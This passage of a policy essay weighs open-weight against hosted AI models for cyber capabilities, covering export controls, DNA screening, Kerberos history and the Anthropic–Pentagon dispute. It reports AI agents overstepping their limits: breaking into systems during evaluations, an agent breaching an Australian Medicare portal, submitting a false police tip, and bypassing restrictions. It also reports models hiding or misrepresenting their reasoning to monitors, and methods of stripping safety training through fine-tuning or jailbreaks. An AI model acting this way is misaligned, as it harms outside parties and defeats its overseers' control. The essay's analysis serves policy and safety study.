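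AISI tested models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks and on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 matched hosted models that were four months older. On the network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months, so the gap in hacking had narrowed.

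A model's score on general benchmarks is a poor guide to its hacking ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored close to Fable 5 on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. But when AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3's hacking ability in July, it did much worse than the best hosted models. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3 still completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts.

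### How long did withholding Mythos Preview buy?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to its Glasswing partners. If AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months holds, a comparable open-weight model would appear between early August and early November.

On 14 August Zhipu introduced GLM-5.3. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published them under a licence that allows almost any use, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. The release therefore came around 28 August, about 143 days after Anthropic's announcement.

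Whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview depends on the test. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in an Anthropic analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic sells hosted models and benefits if an open rival looks dangerous. Blanco (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. However, the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 longer attacks, a record for an open-weight model but behind the leading hosted ones (*Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, AsiaOne, 2026). Counting back Barry's lag of six to seven months from late August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview was public. Keeping Mythos Preview on its servers seems to have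 given Anthropic almost five months of control over this level of exploit writing, and longer over complete attacks.

Defenders used some of this time well. Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, or around 1,250 a week. But that figure counts discoveries, and a flaw found in April was still useful to an attacker in September unless the software's maker had written a fix and its users had installed it. Organisations outside the programme got less of a head start, because Fable 5 sent most requests of this kind to a weaker model.

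### Why nobody can recall published weights

The weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Anyone with a connection of one gigabit per second can download them in about three and a half hours, and the copy then works without Moonshot. The company could delete the original from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but it could not delete other people's copies or make anyone install a safer version.

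A licence can forbid harmful uses, but it is hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though their licence prohibited this.

Someone who runs a downloaded model at home can also avoid the classifiers, logs and account bans. The main safeguard left is refusal training, in which the developer adjusts the weights to make a refusal the most likely response to a harmful request. Anyone with the weights can reverse this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new examples, in this case harmful requests paired with helpful answers. The process is quick because refusal training leaves the model's knowledge in place. In 2023, Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Özcan and colleagues add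 that people can weaken safeguards by accident while fine-tuning a model for an innocent purpose.

Attackers may not even need to fine-tune a model. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers just asked again.

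### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that fine-tuning cannot easily remove. Tamirisa and colleagues published one approach in 2024, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks make little progress. In a paper presented in 2025, Qi and colleagues tested this kind of defence and found that small changes to an attack could defeat safeguards that had seemed durable.

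Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out text about biological threats. The models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. But they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. They were also very small by 2026 standards, about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3.

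Moonshot tried something similar on a leading model in October. It removed hacking data from the text and practice tasks it used to develop Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept the model's general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called the company's account of these changes frank and unusual for a product launch.

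Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology, because a model that is good at coding already has much of the skill needed to attack code. A model that is weak at hacking when released may also improve after someone fine-tunes it on exploits. Maier points out that K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published in July without this precaution. Anyone can still start from those weights. AISI wrote in July that no current approach guarantees safety, although combining several could reduce the risk.

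### Vetted downloads and release thresholds

A developer could give the weights only to organisations it has checked. This suits researchers who need to study a model's internals. Meta shared its first LLaMA model this way, and it leaked within about a week. Every recipient has a complete copy, so carelessness by any one of them can leak the model.

Release thresholds would let developers publish any model below a certain level of danger. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers, with more openness for models that pass rigorous risk assessments. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This self-imposed limit is loose, because a model that exactly matched the best hosted one would not extend the frontier, yet publishing it would end the hosted model's lead.

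Thresholds also bind only the developers who adopt them. As Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The US government's voluntary reviews do little to change this, because they cover only certain hosted models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hosted models therefore get more official scrutiny than downloadable ones, even though downloadable models can't be withdrawn after release.

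### Licensing weights and the First Amendment

A government could require developers to obtain a licence before publishing the weights of powerful models. In the United States, this might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that require official permission to publish.

The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the US government required an export licence to post encryption programs online. A federal appeals panel ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) that source code was protected speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the ruling never became binding. In 2000 another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, in *Junger v. Daley*.

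Weights are less like speech than source code is. Programmers write and read source code, whereas weights come from a training process and nobody can read them as text. But researchers share weights to communicate their results, and a licensing officer could favour some developers over others for political reasons. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether the First Amendment protects weights, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required film censors to decide quickly, go to court to uphold a ban, and carry the burden of proof. A licensing system for weights could meet those conditions, but it would need clear criteria and deadlines, which the order against Fable 5 lacked.

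Even a lawful American licence would have a limited effect. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so by Raschka's measure even the strictest licence for American developers would have left the lag unchanged in December. Congress or the president could instead forbid Americans to use or distribute foreign weights. Mozilla says Washington debated a ban in the summer and decided against it. Such a ban would mostly affect companies that obey the law, since a criminal could download the same weights from a server abroad.

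Chinese rules might matter more. In October China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting exports of AI tools that find vulnerabilities. If officials decided that a general-purpose model such as GLM-5.3 counted as one of these tools, the rules could restrict its export, which no American licence can do.

### Chips for running downloaded models

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after a model's weights are published, if they apply at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate. Nathan Lambert, defending open models, points out that people need computing power and tooling as well as the weights to get a model's full effect (4o4-ai's *Claude Mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*).

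Limits on chips still restrict large-scale use, but a single copy of Kimi K3 fits on three eight-chip H100 servers, about 3 percent of the US remote-access threshold. Users do not have to rent the chips themselves, because many companies host open-weight models for paying customers. AISI estimated that a long attempt at its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with the Claude models it tested.

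Companies that host open-weight models could screen requests and ban users, as Anthropic does, and governments could require them to. But a banned user could switch to a host in another country or rent chips and run the model privately, so these controls would mainly stop people with little money or skill.

### The case for publishing weights

Governments could also leave developers free to publish, as they mostly do now. Supporters of this policy can point to Lambert's observation on 6 October, reported by Blanco, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, which had been released more than a month earlier. This is some evidence against the most dire predictions, but victims rarely learn which model an attacker used. In November the UK's cybersecurity agency named cheap open models as one cause of the recent rise in AI-assisted attacks, though it did not single out GLM-5.3.

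The case for open weights is strong. A hospital or law firm can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending private data to anyone. The model will behave the same way next year, because no provider can change or withdraw it. AISI worries about misuse of open-weight models but also depends on them for some of its safety research, since certain experiments require the weights. Open-weight models also put pressure on prices. In September, Mozilla found that the best one was three points behind the leading hosted model on a major index, at 60 percent of the price.

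Some uses would hardly exist without downloadable models. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and uses a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. In East Africa, farmers with no phone signal diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on their phones.

Open models can also help with defence. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when an OpenAI model accidentally attacked it, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that systems that stop one attack could fend off millions more. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites the incident as proof that open models make defence easier, and accuses hosted providers of lobbying against cheaper rivals. The accusation has some support. According to Lawfare,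 a source close to the Trump administration told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies asked for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Baptista and Chen report that Zhipu also made a fairness argument, saying that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, not just a few providers of hosted models.

Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, told The Next Web that Delangue's claim was overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital needs longer to adapt. This is a good reason to host a model at first instead of publishing it immediately, so that defenders can get a head start. It is a weaker reason to withhold the model permanently, because the head start ends when another developer publishes a similar one.

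Most of the benefits of open weights do not depend on the abilities that cause the most concern. Diagnosing a diseased cassava leaf or keeping a client's documents private does not require a model that can write exploits. A developer could therefore publish a model without a few dangerous skills, as Moonshot tried to do, if those skills stayed out after release. Independent security researchers and small defensive teams would lose the most, because they need the same skills as attackers and are the least likely to pass a hosted provider's vetting.

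## What changes when the software itself is the hazard?

Keeping software on a server prevents less harm when the software is itself dangerous. A single escaped copy can do lasting damage, and a model can cause harm from the server without any customer misusing it. An agent's actions also reach computers that its provider does not own, and the abilities that make a model dangerous are often the ones customers pay for. Athena's staff had almost none of these problems, except with Kerberos, because US law restricted exports of its encryption.

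### The cost of one stray copy

An unauthorized copy of an Athena program cost its vendor a licence fee at most. A student who kept a spreadsheet program after graduating could do nothing with it that a paying customer couldn't. If someone copies a dangerous model off the provider's servers, the harm that hosting is supposed to prevent has already happened, and nobody can get the copy back.

The risk grows with the number of organisations that hold the weights. Suppose there are five, such as a developer, three cloud partners and a government laboratory, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of a leak in any year. Over three years that makes 15 chances, and the probability of at least one leak is

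1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54

A leak is therefore slightly more likely than not. With only one holder, the probability would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent.

The number of holders makes no such difference with chips. If five companies each lost 5 percent of their controlled chips to smugglers every year, about 14 percent of the chips would be gone after three years, and that share would be the same with one company or fifty.

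The 5 percent is an assumption. At 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one leak among the five holders over three years would be 14 percent. The leaks also might not be independent. If the holders all used the same faulty software, their leaks would tend to happen together. The chance of at least one leak would then be lower than 54 percent, but several holders would be more likely to leak at once.

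Three years may also be too long a period to use. Downloadable models usually catch up within months, so a stolen copy gives the thief an advantage only until someone publishes a similar model. Over six months, the chance of a leak from the five holders is about 12 percent. The three-year figure is more relevant to an ability so dangerous that every developer capable of building it refuses to publish a model that has it.

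### The program on the server

Athena's designers trusted the servers and distrusted the workstations. A file server could break down, or an intruder could get into it, but its software would not work around its instructions. With a hosted model, the program that needs monitoring runs on the provider's machines. Identity checks, rate limits and bans do not help, because they apply to customers.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner, and none involved a customer. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity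 safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models.

Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It did not find the fourth, which dated from January 2026, until August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no other case as severe.

Hosting helped here because Anthropic had the transcripts and could search them. It would have had none if someone else had been running a downloaded model. But the transcripts helped only after the event, and Anthropic relied on one of its own models to review what its other models had done.

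Careful vetting of users does not solve the problem either. Britain's AISI is about as trustworthy a user as a provider could find, and it had a similar incident while testing Mythos 5. AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately allowed internet access, as was its normal practice at the time, and the safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Ordinary customers, however, rarely ask a model to break into a network, and they do not get the model without safeguards.

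Anthropic responded with controls on the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it finds either, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also paused some training and moved staff to security work, and the reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous jobs (Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026)).

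Rules for customers also don't limit what a developer deliberately does with its own model. For several months in 2026, Anthropic used an unreleased research model to look for flaws in widely used software. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) details five attacks that the model put together. Two worked against the Chrome and Safari browsers after a single click by the victim, one got past the Android lock screen, one let an attacker disable Windows machines remotely, and one took control of Linux machines without the victim doing anything. Anthropic did this work to help defenders, but only its own internal rules governed who on its staff could use the model and for what.

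### Where a model runs and where it acts

Controls on chips and data centres apply to the place where a model runs. An agent can affect any computer it can reach.

This problem is older than AI. In November 1988, while Athena was still growing, a Cornell student named Robert Morris released a self-copying program from a computer at MIT, and it spread to thousands of machines across the internet. That program could only try the few break-in methods Morris had written into it, whereas an AI agent that fails with one method can look for another, even if nobody asked it to break in.

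On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent was working on a health research task, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it gained access to both public and non-public files. Three other government systems may also have been affected, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "unacceptable" (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*).

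Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that draws on press reports and OpenAI's own account, says the agent found that it could make the server run instructions sent through the portal's public reporting interface, without an account or password. OpenAI noticed only in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity after one of its models attacked Hugging Face. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The government had gone 84 days without hearing from OpenAI. Staff read the email the next day and informed Australia's cyber intelligence agency on 15 September.

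Neither hosting nor chip controls would have prevented this breach. The weights stayed on servers that OpenAI had chosen, no banned customer was using them, and the number of chips was irrelevant. Australia had no control over those servers and could only have protected itself by fixing its portal. But hosting gave OpenAI records that eventually revealed the breach, and it would have let the company stop the agent if anyone had been watching.

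Anthropic reported a milder set of cases on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds of behaviour:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have.
- It got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
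- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the break-ins during its cybersecurity evaluations. It called most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

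One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models, was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It submitted the form, suggesting that it might have information about a killing. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Even a weak model can submit a false tip, so restricting only the strongest models would not prevent such incidents.

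Anthropic then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could be sure of controlling its agents (Europa Press, *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA*, 2026). The measure is crude but reliable, because a model with no connection cannot submit a form to the police. It suggests that Anthropic did not think monitoring was enough. But the suspension covers only the company's own tests, and customers buy agents largely to do things on the internet.

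A case from August shows how this can go wrong for a customer. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) describes an Australian named Andrew who asked OpenClaw, an agent program using Claude as its model, to book him a place in a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software that let it reserve classes months earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another person from a waiting list, which Andrew had not asked it to do.

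The harm was small, but a classifier checking Andrew's request would have found nothing to block. Anthropic could have recognized the problem only from the commands Claude proposed along the way, and OpenClaw, not Anthropic, controlled whether those commands ran.

### Screening orders for DNA

Anthropic's research model had to work out how to attack a browser to show that it was vulnerable. A criminal would want the same ability. When one program is both the product and the hazard, the provider has to separate good uses from bad ones. Athena's staff rarely had to make that distinction for a compiler.

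Companies that make DNA to order have a similar problem. In 2002, researchers in New York State reported that they had built an infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, using pieces of DNA they had ordered. The same kind of order might come from a vaccine laboratory or someone planning an attack.

Many suppliers therefore screen their orders. Their software compares each ordered sequence with the sequences of known dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If there is a match, staff check who the customer is and what the DNA is for before deciding whether to fill the order. Several large suppliers formed a consortium in 2009 to screen orders consistently, and the US government issued voluntary guidance the following year.

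DNA suppliers screen orders much as Anthropic and OpenAI screen requests about hacking. In both cases, the supplier keeps control of the production equipment, reviews each request, and relies on the customer's identity when the request alone doesn't show whether it is safe to fill. Screening is easier for DNA in one respect, because suppliers can compare an order with a list of known dangerous sequences, and no such list exists for questions to a language model. Both systems have trouble with customers who split a suspicious request into innocent-looking pieces, especially if they send the pieces to different suppliers.

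Benchtop synthesizers weaken the screening because they make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, where no outside supplier sees the order. The manufacturer can still vet the buyer, build screening software into the machine, and require the machine to connect to a server before it makes anything. Google uses a similar arrangement for its Gemini servers on customers' premises. In both cases, the customer has physical possession of the machine and plenty of time to tamper with it.

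A benchtop machine is still easier to control than a downloaded model. It needs chemical supplies, which often come from its manufacturer, and its owner cannot copy it. Many of these machines make only short strands, and joining them into longer ones takes skill. The spread of benchtop machines therefore weakens screening only gradually.

DNA screening can be useful even if it is imperfect. A determined expert might get around it, but it can stop people who lack the skill or equipment to make DNA themselves, as long as ordering DNA is much easier than making it. Imperfect controls on a hosted model can also be useful, as long as the hosted service is the easiest way to get a dangerous ability.

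### Kerberos without its encryption

Kerberos used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an encryption method that the US government published in the 1970s. Athena needed DES to protect passwords, but a foreign government or criminal could use it to hide messages from American intelligence agencies. US law therefore restricted exports of encryption software. The government saw a stray copy abroad as a harm in itself, as a stray copy of a dangerous model would be.

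According to *Kerberos 4*, MIT's developers dealt with this by removing all the encryption code to make a version they could send abroad, known as Bones. Besides the DES routines, they had to remove the code that called them. *Export request (CJR) filed for Kerberos Bones* (1994), an application asking the US government to treat Bones as publicly available technical data, reports this removal and states that the software contained "no encryption routines or hooks for encryption".

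Bones was of little use for security, because without encryption anyone on the network could read a ticket or forge one.

Eric Young, at Bond University in Australia, replaced the missing parts by writing his own version of DES and restoring the calls, and he named the result eBones. On 13 September 1990, Richard Oxbrow announced it on MIT's own Kerberos mailing list and said where anyone could download it from a computer in Australia. The announcement, Oxbrow (1990), in *KB kerberos (export Bones.tar.Z)*, includes a list of the files. The patch that restored the calls took up 16 kilobytes in compressed form and the DES routines 33, together about 7 percent of the 666-kilobyte package.

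Young's first version was not quite compatible with MIT's, and he had tested it on only one kind of computer. He planned to fix the incompatibility by checking his routines against MIT's, which came in compiled form with a version of Unix sold by DEC, one of Athena's two sponsors. His encryption library outlasted eBones. A note he wrote about using it with Bones is in the source code of OpenSSL, which many websites have used to encrypt their connections.

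Young had written the encryption in eBones outside the United States, so American export law did not apply to it, and people could legally use eBones anywhere. The original Kerberos also left the country. *Kerberos availability* (Scanlon, 1995) quotes someone who had seen a fully working copy in Australia and said that people had exported the full version illegally.

The rules did cause some delay and inconvenience, partly for Americans. In 1998, developers of NetBSD, a free operating system, discussed moving their encryption software out of the United States. One of them pointed out on the NetBSD mailing list (1998) that most people with experience of the newer Kerberos 5 were American or lived in the United States, so the move would have kept them from working on it directly. A Swedish university was writing its own version of Kerberos 5, but he did not think it was ready to use.

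The export rules failed to keep Kerberos inside the United States, but the case is a poor guide to hosted models. Young could rebuild the encryption because DES was a published standard and because he could see from the Bones source code where the encryption belonged. The provider of a hosted model publishes neither the weights nor anything that would let a programmer reconstruct them.

The episode is more relevant to developers who publish a model after removing its dangerous skills, as Moonshot tried to do with hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro. Like Bones, such a model is nearly complete, and its safety depends on how hard it is to put back what is missing. Putting back DES took one programmer's time. The *Deep Ignorance* results suggest that restoring knowledge of biological weapons may be considerably harder, though perhaps not restoring hacking skills.

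### Keeping the strongest models internal

A company that cannot separate a model's good uses from its bad ones could keep the model internal. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that people at both companies were debating this in November. More than two dozen sources told her that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. One proposal was to keep future leading models for internal use and sell products made with them, for example in science or mathematics. Customers would benefit from the models' work but could not send them requests.

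This would solve several problems with hosting. Without access to the model, outsiders could not jailbreak it, resellers could not sell its use, and competitors could not collect its answers in bulk for distillation. Fewer organisations would also need the weights. If the company ran the model only on its own machines, the five holders in the earlier example would become one, and the chance of a leak over three years would fall from 54 percent to 14 percent.

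But keeping a model internal does not stop the model itself from causing harm. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses its models itself. This reply is right, although Anthropic makes its money by selling access to models and so has a commercial reason to resist the proposal. The incidents of 2026 support it. Restricting models to internal use would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face or the Medicare breach. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of its own training and evaluation activity.

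The employees' worries are also largely about control inside the company. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models had been difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. The sources are anonymous and outsiders can't check their claims about unreleased models, but the companies' own incident reports make the general concern credible.

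Keeping a model internal could even make some of its faults harder to find. Researchers at Amazon, not Anthropic, discovered the gap in Fable 5's safeguards that led to the model's shutdown. Only the developer's staff, and any outside evaluators it admitted, could find such a gap in an internal model. The developer might also put less work into safeguards if it had no customers who could misuse the model. Defenders would have to wait for the developer to look for flaws on their behalf, although Anthropic's work with its research model suggests this can produce useful results.

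The proposal is therefore a reasonable way to deal with misuse by customers, but the company would still need to monitor the model and limit what it can reach, just as it would after a release. Both companies told Mills that they might slow down. OpenAI had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases, and Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model so it could improve security. Some employees wanted the companies to stop training new models. Stopping would prevent harm from future models, but the ones that worried these employees were already running on the companies' servers.

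## Who controls the companies that hold the models, and what does dependence on them cost?

Hosting gives a few companies power over everyone who uses their models, and it also gives power to any government or business partner that can pressure those companies. Customers have little say in how that power is used. The clearest case so far is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, in which a federal appeals court accepted that a supplier's influence over its own model can be a security risk.

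### Stallman's case against other people's servers

Richard Stallman started the free software movement in September 1983 while working at MIT, four months after the university launched Athena. The movement holds that people should be able to run, study, change and share the programs they use. In *Who does that server really serve?*, Stallman argues that nobody should use someone else's server for a job they could in principle do with their own copy of a program.

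People who use a program on someone else's server don't have a copy of it, while people who buy ordinary commercial software at least have a copy, even if they can't easily find out what it does or change it. Server users must send the operator their data, which has the same effect as spyware, and the operator can change the program whenever it likes, which has the same effect as a back door. Publishing the server's source code does not give users control, because the operator still decides what runs.

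Stallman judges a service by whose computing the server does. He rejects translation services because translating your own letter is your own computing. He accepts blogs, which are communication, and Wikipedia, which is a joint project. He also accepts renting a server if the customer chooses the software on it. He warns readers not to buy thin clients unless they own the server.

Athena mostly passes this test because its programs ran on a workstation the student controlled, but a hosted AI model clearly fails it. The restriction that Anthropic hid in Claude Fable 5 at launch was the kind of silent change Stallman had warned about. By his standard, a company should download an open-weight model and run it on chips it owns or rents.

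Stallman describes the user's position accurately, but his argument concerns only users' control over their own computing. If someone uses a model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital also has an interest, which his test doesn't include. Users who followed his advice would also be using models several months behind the best hosted ones.

### Shevlane's reply

Shevlane concedes that structured access could centralize power, but he doubts that publishing a model would spread it. Someone who downloads a model can use it as they like but gains no power over how others use it. "Democratizing" AI may mean that many people can use it, or that people decide together how developers should design it and what others may do with it. Publishing a model lets more people use it but makes collective control harder, since nobody can enforce a joint decision on copies already in circulation.

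He also doubts that the weak would benefit most from free access. If every shop sold handcuffs, the police would still be the ones making arrests, because the law allows them to. Nor can an employee ask to use surveillance software on the boss. A provider that keeps control of its model could even refuse to serve governments that want to use it for political repression.

Shevlane's distinction between freedom and power is sound but does not by itself favour hosting. Customers of a hosted model also have no say in the rules, and they have less freedom than people who download a model. His remedy is regulation, which so far covers only part of what providers do. The handcuffs comparison works for surveillance but not for programming or security research, which people can do without legal authority. An independent researcher who fails a provider's vetting gains a great deal from a model that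 anyone can download.

### Authority without consequences

Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, makes a narrower objection. The provider knows the most about a model's dangers, but it doesn't know each customer's contracts, local laws or approval procedures, and the customer usually bears the consequences when something goes wrong. Wang calls this "authority without consequence".

Suppose a bank's AI agent is about to send a file to an outside auditor. Whether it should depends on the bank's agreements and the rules for its clients' data, and the bank will be held responsible for any leak. Wang would let the provider decide whether a dangerous ability is available but give the bank the final decision on each action, with a record of who approved it and why. Wang works for a private company, Ond Holdings, and recommends a record-keeping design from earlier work on the same idea.

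This division is sensible for most business decisions, but it works less well when the consequences fall on an outsider. When the Australian's gym agent removed another person from a waiting list, that person bore the consequences, not the Australian or the provider. A customer's willingness to take a risk is a poor reason to allow an action that will harm someone else.

### Investors who are also suppliers

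The companies that hold the models depend on larger ones. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, a stake worth $60.6 billion by February 2026, according to Grogan's *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026). Amazon also sells Anthropic chips and cloud computing, and sells Claude to its own customers. Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI, in which it has invested about $13 billion. In Grogan's view, neither developer could exist without depending on a cloud company.

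Amazon's part in the June shutdown shows how much a partner can matter, but it isn't evidence that Amazon used its stake as leverage. Amazon stood to lose from a shutdown as an investor and as a seller of the model.

### Anthropic's two conditions

The Pentagon had used Claude for more than a year before its dispute with Anthropic. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. From March 2025, national security agencies used special versions called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms allowed uses including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

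That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept two:

- The Pentagon could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible.
- The Pentagon could not use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic thought the model was not reliable enough, given what a mistake could cost.

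Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. Yet on the morning of 4 March his under secretary, Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

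### What Anthropic could do to the Pentagon's copy

In the four-page memorandum giving the government's reasons, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected to the company's "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press, and to an executive who had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. Press reports linked that remark to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

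Anthropic had much less control over Claude Gov than it has over an ordinary hosted model. After delivering Claude Gov to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The model recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic could not read them. Anthropic's two conditions were contractual promises that it had no technical means of enforcing. To change the Pentagon's model, it had to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before using.

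### The California ruling

The designation rested on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. Judge Rita Lin decided the California case, which concerned the first law, on 27 August. That law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition and that Hegseth had acted arbitrarily. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a proper hearing beforehand.

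By then the government had retreated from its claim about back doors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that Anthropic had lost its "trust", partly through statements to the press. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, but she objected to the wider penalties, such as the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

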